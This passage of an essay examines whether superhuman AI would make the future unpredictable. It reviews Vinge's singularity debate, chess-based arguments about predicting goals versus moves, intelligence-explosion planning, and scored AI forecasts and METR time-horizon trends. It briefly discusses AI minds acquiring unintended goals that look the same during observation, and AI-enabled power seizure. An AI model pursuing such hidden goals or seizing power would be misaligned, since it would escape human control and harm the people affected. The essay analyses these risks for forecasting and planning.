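In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect research effort to grow fast enough to outweigh the fall in research productivity. They estimate that if current trends continue until AI systems do as much research as humans, the systems' research effort will then keep growing at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about eleven months to make up for an eighteen-fold fall in productivity, a fall that took 43 years in the chip industry. But the trends may not last that long, and some experiments take time however much thought goes into them.

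Vinge's argument depends on superhuman minds eventually surpassing us about as far as we surpass goldfish, even if that takes much longer than months. Thorstad's doubts still apply, because slow improvement may stop before it gets that far. But even if he is wrong, and such minds do arrive and drive progress, it does not follow that people will be unable to predict the future.

### Whether people could understand a greater mind

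Hanson organized the fullest debate on this in 1998. According to his introduction, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, 13 of them did, and Vinge replied. Vinge was used to hearing that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as a person, but he noticed that these commentators objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

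In his comment, *Some Skepticism*, Hanson denied that creatures stand in a single line of intelligence in which each finds those well above it baffling. (The Technium, Kelly's site, makes the same objection and compares this picture to the old idea of an evolutionary ladder with humans near the top.) He believed instead that there is a threshold, which humans crossed when they acquired general language. The theory of computation has a similar threshold. A pocket calculator can do only the operations its makers built into it, but a general-purpose computer can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out step by step. Given enough memory and time, a home computer from 1985 could in principle run any program that runs on a supercomputer today.

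On this view, a goldfish can't understand us because it can't think abstractly, and how much less intelligent it is than us matters little. People can think abstractly, and they know a good deal about minds from computer science, psychology and the study of animals. Hanson therefore expected people to understand the general nature of many possible minds, including some much more capable than their own. He admitted that the best account of such minds might require concepts nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think these concepts couldn't be explained to us.

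Nobody can rule out a further threshold that we have not crossed and have no conception of, but there is some evidence against one, at least for step-by-step reasoning. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have proposed several very different definitions of what a procedure can compute, and the main ones all turned out to cover exactly the same problems.

The larger difficulty for Hanson is time. The owner of the 1985 computer might wait centuries for an answer. If a superhuman mind reached a decision in a billion steps, a person checking one step a second, forty hours a week and fifty weeks a year, would need about 139 years to check them all. Hanson pointed out that groups understand things that none of their members do. A thousand people could finish in about seven weeks if the work divided evenly among them, but by then the mind might have made millions more decisions. Humphreys found this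 kind of opacity in computer simulations.

In his post of July 1998, Sullivan accepted that this could happen but still sided with Hanson. He thought that greater minds would be bigger and faster but still understandable, in principle and eventually in detail, though the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came. He compared it to an old computer chip trying to break codes that a much newer chip changes every day. Understanding that comes too late is no use to a forecaster, who needs the answer before the event. Under Hanson's threshold, people would probably understand roughly what kind of mind they face, but would be unlikely to follow its reasoning in time.

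Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, thought that even insects cope with humans better than the comparison with lower animals suggests. Insects probably don't understand anything, as we use the word, so we learn little from the fact that they don't understand us. Finney asked instead whether an insect's built-in picture of the world works when it deals with people. A butterfly keeps away from large animals, and it is right to keep away from people, since some of them would try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans very successfully. Finney concluded that people might also be able to predict some simple things about how superhuman minds will behave, while missing nearly everything about how they think.

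This is a good reason to reject the claim that we could predict nothing at all, but it is less comforting than it sounds. The butterfly can avoid large animals because butterflies have always had to, but that does not prepare it for a farmer who ploughs up the meadow. Vinge made a similar point in a 2008 interview with Orban. He said that even Stone Age hunters must have seemed unnaturally adaptable to the animals around them, because people could learn a new way to hunt much faster than natural selection could produce a new kind of predator. The animals could probably still predict by instinct where people would walk, but not the hunting methods that killed them.

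### What people could predict without understanding it

Finney's insect example also counts against inferring that we cannot predict something because we do not understand it. That inference is wrong for ordinary technology, since a tram passenger can predict what the tram will do without being able to explain how it works. A greater mind might be different because it can change its methods whenever it finds a better one, while the tram runs the same way every day. The commentators of 1998 looked for features of the future that would not depend on the mind's methods, and found some in its goals and in the laws of nature.

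Bostrom's comment, *Singularity and Predictability*, takes unpredictability to mean that we can predict nothing beyond a certain point, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. He agreed with Vinge that a Singularity was one of the more likely scenarios, but he doubted that it would be unpredictable in this sense and regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. He considered the claim very strong because it means that nobody could obtain knowledge of the world after the Singularity, not just that nobody has it yet. If the claim were true, we would have no reason to try to make the Singularity turn out well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help, though this unwelcome consequence does not show that the claim is false.

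His argument against it starts from values:

1. People will build the first superhuman minds, or become them, so they should be able to influence what those minds value.
2. The minds' advanced technology will enable them to make the world conform to their values.
3. So to predict what the world will be like, it may be enough to work out the values of the people who build them.

Bostrom suggested listing the values that influential people are fairly likely to hold when the first such mind appears. Each value would be satisfied as fully as possible by some state of the world, and he predicted that the world would probably settle into one of these states. He called this the track hypothesis because once events started along one of these tracks, they would follow it to the end.

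The argument depends most on its first step. In 1998 Bostrom noted that a superhuman mind might acquire values its builders had not intended, but he thought this required a serious mistake. His example was a mind whose only purpose is to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible. He wrote that such a mind could exist, but that it is hard to see why anyone would choose to build it. Sixteen years later he spent much of *Superintelligence* explaining how easily well-meaning builders could end up with something like it. Even if the builders make no mistake, a forecaster must still predict what the builders will value. Szabo's remark that hardly anyone in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution suggests this is not easy, even over a couple of decades.

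Some of Bostrom's predictions do not depend on knowing a superhuman mind's values. He expected such a mind to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, presumably because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal. If several such minds competed, he expected that people could use economics to predict parts of their behaviour.

The physicist Michael Nielsen also argued that prediction doesn't require certainty, only a reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. By this standard, he thought it "ridiculous" to say that we can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, since we can at least rule some things out.

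His examples come from physics and computer science. Einstein's 1905 theory implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no mind will ever signal that fast. In 1982 two groups of researchers, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have also proved that no ordinary computer can solve certain problems efficiently, because the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A superhuman mind running on such computers could not solve them efficiently either.

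These limits support quite definite forecasts. If the first superhuman mind appears in 2100, nothing it sends out will reach a star 1,000 light years away before 3100. Such forecasts depend on the physics being right. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably not shone on the Earth for as long as 100 million years, because he knew of no source of energy that could keep it burning longer. He acknowledged that there might be sources then unknown, and nuclear fusion turned out to be one. Computer scientists also rely on many limits they have not proved, and a mind better at mathematics might show that some of these do not exist.

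Where the limits are real, they refute the claim that we can predict nothing, but they leave most practical questions open. A parent cannot work out whether her children will have jobs from the fact that nothing travels faster than light. Nielsen was unsure whether we could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, and he noted that researchers find such forecasts difficult even for today's society. Bostrom's argument from values would answer more of these questions if it worked.

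### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess gives a precise example of a case in which someone can predict a stronger mind's success without predicting its actions. Chess organizations give players Elo ratings based on their results. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the better player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

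A world champion rated about 2,800 has a 1,200-point advantage over a club player rated about 1,600. The power of ten is then 10⁻³, so the champion's expected score is 1/1.001, or about 0.999, and the champion should drop about one point in a thousand games. Players so far apart seldom meet, so the last digit is an extrapolation, but the club player can be practically certain who will win.

He is much worse at predicting the moves. Some are obvious, such as taking back a piece. Suppose he guesses half of them correctly, which would be quite good. If each guess is independent, his chance of predicting forty moves in a row is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Trying harder wouldn't fix this, because if he could always predict the champion's moves, he could play them himself and would be just as strong.

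Vinge's strong claim is correct about actions of this kind. A person who could predict exactly what a superhuman mind would do in every situation could take the same actions himself, so he would be no less capable than it. But the club player facing such a mind can predict very reliably that it will win. If draws are ignored, giving it a 99.9% chance of winning has an average squared error of about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for calling the game even.

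Yudkowsky, who belongs to the intelligence explosion school, made this point central to his account of intelligence. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport.

In his other example, the world champion Garry Kasparov plays a weaker player, and an observer assigns probabilities to Kasparov's next move, say 50% for one move, 30% for another and 20% for a third. If Kasparov were replaced by a machine that picked moves at random with those probabilities, its next move would be just as hard for the observer to predict. But the observer expects Kasparov to win, and should be much less confident in the machine, because it will sooner or later pick a bad move that the observer wrongly thought Kasparov might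 play. The observer's confidence in Kasparov therefore comes from knowing what Kasparov is trying to do and how good he is at it, rather than from expecting particular moves.

The method works only if the observer knows the player's goal, and this matters more the more capable the player is. Suppose the club player is only 60% sure that the champion is trying to win, because the champion may be trying to lose to cheer him up. A champion who wants to lose will manage it, so the forecast of a champion win drops from 99.9% to about 60%. A complete beginner's goal would make little difference, because he lacks the skill to beat the club player. With a very strong player, the result depends almost entirely on the goal, so an observer who assumes the wrong goal will confidently predict the wrong result.

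The rules of chess define the goal. The friend driving to the airport has said where he is going, and people know from experience what friends usually want. Bostrom's forecast from values would also rest on a known goal if engineers could specify a superhuman mind's goal and check that it had no other. The forecast would be much weaker if they could only infer the goal from how the mind behaved before it became superhuman, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour in the situations they have observed. For example, someone who has only seen a chess champion win games with prize money cannot tell whether the champion loves winning or only the money until the champion plays a game without a prize.

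Knowing the goal may not be enough to predict the outcome when several minds compete. If two equally strong players each want to win, the formula gives each an expected score of ½, even if both are brilliant. An observer could still predict that the game will not end with a silly blunder. Similarly, Bostrom expected competing minds to behave in economically rational ways, but an observer could not predict from this whose values will shape the world.

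Knowing a mind's goal also lets us predict only part of the outcome. The club player doesn't know which checkmate he will suffer, but this hardly matters because only the result counts in chess. Outside chess, the other effects of pursuing a goal matter a great deal. Suppose everyone knows that a superhuman mind aims to end malaria. We can predict that malaria will end, but not whether the mind will use a vaccine, alter mosquitoes or drain the wetlands, which would have very different effects on the world. Bostrom's own example is a mind that aims for as much pleasure as possible. Somebody who knew this might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would achieve it, or to imagine what the resulting experiences would feel like. Bostrom accepted that in this sense such minds could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, even if we could predict a good deal about them.

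Vinge had once suggested the same kind of prediction. In the 1998 exchange, he recalled saying that after a Singularity any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. Nielsen's examples persuaded him that some clear goals are still unattainable, but his suggestion was nonetheless a prediction about results that left the methods completely open. Such a prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing beyond the Singularity is knowable.

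### Vinge's replies

In his answer to Hanson, Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against the idea that any creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels in some general way, though perhaps slowly. He gave reasons for his intuition against it, but admitted that several depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, especially the comparison to networks of computers whose parts join and separate.

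He then separated a mild claim from a strong one. The mild claim is that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and "qualitatively less understandable". He still found this very credible. He also still supported the strong claim, that such progress would be unknowable, but only as an intuition. He said that a more level-headed view like Hanson's had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

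A superhuman mind might be easier to understand if its self-aware part were no greater than a human intellect. Vinge imagined a creature whose conscious part was like a human mind, but whose extraordinarily good "intuition" would sort and connect vast amounts of information before any of it reached awareness. Most human mental work also happens outside awareness. A person might understand the creature's decisions about as well as those of a company director, without being able to retrace the work behind them.

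The mild claim is much easier to defend, but it does not imply that foresight ends. A forecaster might do worse after the first superhuman minds than before and still beat the baseline on many questions. Hanson had drawn the same contrast when he wrote that he saw no sharp horizon, only a view that fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", though he accepted that a greater variety of minds might thicken the fog. If the mild claim is true and the change is quick, there would still be an onset of a kind, since forecasts would get worse from about a certain date, but it would be wrong to call it a wall.

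Hanson told the list afterwards that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally. Hanson granted that superhuman minds might think in radically different ways from us, and he thought the remaining disagreement was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants keep improving their technology for another billion years, they may become something we can hardly imagine. Vinge's radical claim was that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson complained that Vinge had offered little analysis to support it.

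If superhuman minds developed gradually over many thousands of years, there would be no onset. Vinge's claim therefore depends on the rapid growth that Thorstad disputes, even if the speed of growth doesn't affect whether one mind can understand another. Slower growth also makes it more likely that people will improve along with their machines, as Moravec intended to do.

Hanson had also complained that the word "unknowable" stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and that some of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke them in turn. Vinge did not quite do so, but replied that despite his intuition, he liked to speculate about superhuman minds, and that if the transition is slow "it is a matter of life and death that we do so". He attached a 1996 essay as an example, which he jokingly called one possible "flavor of unknowability". In the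 essay, billions of linked minds merge and split as their work requires. Competition between them is less deadly than competition between animals because the losers' knowledge survives and the losers keep taking part, as with bacteria that exchange genes and people whose companies fail.

Ten years later, Vinge moved away from the mild claim, telling Orban that he was probably "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. He again used the example of a goldfish, which could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon. But he also said that if the transition takes years, humanity's actions will be important in affecting the outcome, and he hoped the effect would be beneficial. People can aim for a beneficial effect only if they have some idea which actions make which outcomes more likely.

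Even so, Vinge was wary of detailed planning. He told Orban that everyone knows some things could be extremely dangerous, but that we don't understand cause and effect well enough to say which will be dangerous when. This difficulty already existed in 2008, when there were no superhuman minds. His remedy was to use the internet, which some people call a Singularity, as a tool for foresight that draws on the knowledge of as many people as possible, because he trusted that more than any panel of experts.

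### Planning for an intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organization Forethought, try to plan for the period Vinge called unknowable. They think AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technical progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours.

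Such a decade would be hard because people would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the last century with all its actual technology, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments and courts also keep to fixed schedules, and institutions usually learn from their mistakes over decades. The idea resembles Vinge's mild claim. Faster progress would bring the prediction horizon much closer, but people could still predict some of what lies before it.

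They also expect the acceleration to be uneven. AI should speed up research most where thinking or simulation is enough, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. It should help less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. This is a forecast about what minds at least as capable as ours will do, made without describing any of their discoveries. It relies on the fact that a clinical trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, however clever the researcher is. People will be able to check the forecast by comparing how quickly the fields advance.

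MacAskill and Moorhouse derive a list of "grand challenges" from forecasts like these. Whoever controls the most capable AI might seize power. New weapons might spread, including some based on technologies nobody has concretely anticipated yet. Governments might have to decide quickly what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space. For each challenge, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people need to act now or can leave the problem to more capable AI later. They argue that some problems will arrive before people have AI they can trust to solve them, and that some solutions will work only if people agree on them early.

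An agreement to share power, for example, has to come early. Countries can accept one while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the winner will have little reason to sign once it has won. We can reason this way without knowing what a superhuman mind would invent, because the argument relies on how people and governments behave when they have an advantage. It also assumes that they will still be making the important decisions for some time after AI overtakes them at research. The same is true of the proposal to distribute data centres and chip production among several democratic countries, which helps only as long as computing power depends on factories that somebody can guard.

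The plans are therefore most useful for the years just before and during the transition, when people and their institutions still shape events. They are less useful for a later world in which superhuman minds make all the decisions, because forecasts of that world depend, as Bostrom's did, on what those minds value. MacAskill and Moorhouse address this partly by trying to ensure that the politicians and company heads with the most power over the technology are responsible, competent and accountable. If they succeed, future forecasters will have a better idea of the goals that the first superhuman minds are given.

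## Whether AI forecasts fail for everyone or only for some

Plans for an intelligence explosion rely on forecasts of AI, and enough of these have reached their target dates for people to score them. If human foresight were nearing a structural limit, experts should be forecasting no better than non-experts, errors should run in both directions, and lead times should be shrinking.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

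In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued for a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work. Many readers accused him of believing the hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his and others' forecasts with what had happened since, and concluded that he had underestimated AI progress.

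Some of the forecasts are about the benchmarks FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems. Another forecast is about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize for each.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
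| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Human time for software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
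| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium ones | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters, including Todd: no | No |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks someone would have forecast fairly well by expecting whatever these executives promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

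Todd blames two mistakes for his own misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one, but progress continued at the new rate. He also misread benchmark curves. On the curve these scores followed, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. This suggests much of the unpredictability was subjective, since he reduced it by changing his method.

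### Whether knowing more helped

Todd's ranking covers eighteen months of fast progress, when whoever expected the most progress would come out ahead, with or without good reasons. So although the ranking seems to show that knowledge helped, it may not be evidence against a structural limit on forecasting.

An older and larger set of forecasts helps to separate knowledge from optimism. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By 2025 the answers to 38 of them were known. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.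 Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters' average was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%.

If each of the four questions is treated as yes-or-no, the superforecasters' average squared error was 0.82 and the experts' was 0.58. Someone who gave every question a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. But all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the misses are closer to one error than to four independent ones.

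The experts may have forecast AI better than the superforecasters because they expect a lot from the technology they work on, rather than because they knew more about it. The same habit would have made their forecasts worse on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

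Educated members of the public did much worse than both. Their typical score was about as bad as that of the third-worst participant in a hundred, so some knowledge or skill did matter. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the present trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the first rule, but it did not beat the second. Measured against these rules, most individual forecasters had no useful foresight even two or three years ahead. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The questions ranged from bioweapons to solar power, so this weakness is not evidence that AI in particular has become unforeseeable.

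Experts were also badly wrong in one case where they weren't optimistic. In the survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the forecast for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it much sooner, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

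### What insiders expect

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026) asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, mostly the same questions. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff and 39% of the US adults expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while employed Americans expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs.

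Among both the adults and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median answers implied US economic growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the staff.

The disagreement between the staff and the adults is mostly about the future, and nobody can yet say which group is right about 2030. The comprehension gap between them is small, at least as far as the survey measured it. The disagreement may come from experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the adults said that it cuts some task to a quarter of the time or less. It may also come from selection, because people who expect little of AI seldom take jobs at AI companies.

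Insiders may have better evidence too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was allowed to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Part of an outside forecaster's uncertainty therefore comes from not having evidence that others have seen. Seeing it would not settle everything, because METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were themselves very unsure how to put it together.

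### The time-horizon trend

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR's "time horizons". METR gives software tasks to skilled people and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. One can write it as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, b says how steeply success falls off, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 0.86, a model with a horizon of ten hours succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks.

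METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

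A forecaster in March 2025 who expected the past rate to continue still had to choose which past rate to use. Over twenty months, doubling every seven months would turn one hour into about 7 hours, while doubling every 3.6 months would turn it into about 47. Both forecasts extend a past trend, and the figure of 27 hours lies between them. Todd faced this difficulty in early 2025, and it is harder to call a mistake of method than his misreading of the curves. With only about a year of faster progress to go on, perhaps nobody could have known whether it would last.

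In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others by as much as individuals usually differ. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the doubling time.

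Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a model can go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models made the easier gain between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, and early 2025. Some of the apparent acceleration after 2023 may therefore come from the uneven scale.

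METR also says in the title of its November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR's collection had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. The shortage had made estimates very imprecise by March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12.5 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings, which is 13 months of progress at the rate METR reported in November. The best evaluators in the field therefore could not measure the capabilities of a model already on sale to within a year of progress.

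That uncertainty about the present makes forecasts hard to score. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her first forecast. But METR had changed the tasks, and she had been thinking of tasks like the old ones, so it is unclear which forecast was better.

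### Whether the errors run one way

Nearly everyone's benchmark forecasts erred in the same direction, as the "(again)" in Cotra's title suggests. Forecasters can correct a consistent error, and the misses of 2022 were public by 2025.

Some of the most aggressive forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Two of those forecasters checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it gave the largest AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about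 $65 billion a year.

In November the same group was surprised again, this time by faster progress than it expected. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of their scenario, which they called "very unexpected". They now all think that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

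Published dates for AGI have also moved back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that forecasters moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025, when only Todd moved his closer. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. The post notes that a consistent forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she could, she should make the revision now. Dates that only ever moved closer would have pointed to a correctable bias. Because these moved in both directions, the second sign of a structural limit is present to some degree in AGI forecasts, though hardly at all in benchmark forecasts.

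### Vinge's window

Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and about four years of his window remain.

Vinge extended the trend in computer hardware to predict when the singularity would begin, and his 25-year window was a modest claim. He trusted the trend enough to date the start of a period whose events he thought nobody could predict. His method belongs to the school of accelerating change, and so far it has worked better than many experts' intuitions.

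Well-informed people still disagree about whether the window will close on time. Lifland and colleagues' date for automated research would fall inside it, while the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it comes this century. These are different milestones. The institute's AGI has to outperform 90th-percentile professionals across occupations, and the question asks when more than half of the panellists will say it exists. Predicting what other people will judge to be true is easy to confuse with predicting what is true. The institute revised a report after a blogger, titotal, explained an error over a question framed this way, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*, which presented this panel.

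The panel could eventually help test the third sign, shrinking lead times, because it questions experts repeatedly over three years. For now, only a rough estimate is available. If people can foresee five doublings of AI's time horizon, they could see 35 months ahead when it doubled every seven months, but only 18 months ahead when it doubles every 3.6 months. That would be a real loss of foresight, but lead times would shrink no further if the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months.

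### Numbers and what they stand for

Forecasters who extended the faster trend got AI's benchmark scores roughly right, and even the superforecasters' revenue figure was reached only about five months early. The 2054 forecast missed by some 28 years. It was about what AI would actually do, which can't be inferred from a benchmark score. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Someone who had predicted the 94% exactly could still have believed that open problems were decades away.

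The same kind of inference can fail in the other direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI for research. At 80% success, the horizons that people extrapolate from METR's work were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in practice and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months. But Naam also found that the gap grew between June and October, so real work does not trail the benchmarks by a constant 18 months.

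One likely reason is that a computer can check the answer to a programming or mathematics problem, so companies can train models on millions of such answers. They have no such check for choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone forecasting AI's effect on a law firm in 2028 has to guess how much of the firm's work resembles tasks a computer can check, because time-horizon charts don't show this.

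Predicting which problems AI will solve is even harder than predicting how many. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. A forecaster with the right growth rate might have expected a large number, but would have had little basis for saying which ones, because that depended on arguments nobody had found yet. Popper described this limit on prediction, which existed before AI.

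Most forecasts of how society will respond to AI are for dates that haven't arrived yet. Todd and most other forecasters were right that the economy would look much the same by now, but that was easy to predict only eighteen months ahead. In the Anthropic survey, people who disagree about the technology already agree about what it would do to jobs, which suggests that later disagreements will come from differing views of the technology.

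### A proof that came before its explanation

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann had stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and through them it controls how the prime numbers are spread out. One consequence is that the number of primes up to x, written π(x), is never far from a smooth estimate, li(x). For every x from 2,657 upwards,

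$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A second version, posted on 25 November, had 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A person reading one line every ten seconds, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years for the first version and just over five weeks for the second.

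On 21 November, people knew that the hypothesis was true, although nobody could have read the proof. They knew it much as Weber's passenger knows that the tram will stop. Lean's checker is a fairly small program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. To rely on the result, a mathematician has to trust that program and confirm that the theorem it checked is the one Riemann meant. This takes far less reading than the proof would.

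That is enough to use the result. Mathematicians had spent more than a century working out what would follow if the hypothesis were true, including the formula above, which Lowell Schoenfeld published in 1976. All of those consequences became established facts on the same day. People had foreseen them in detail without knowing the proof or whether one existed, but most had not foreseen the date.

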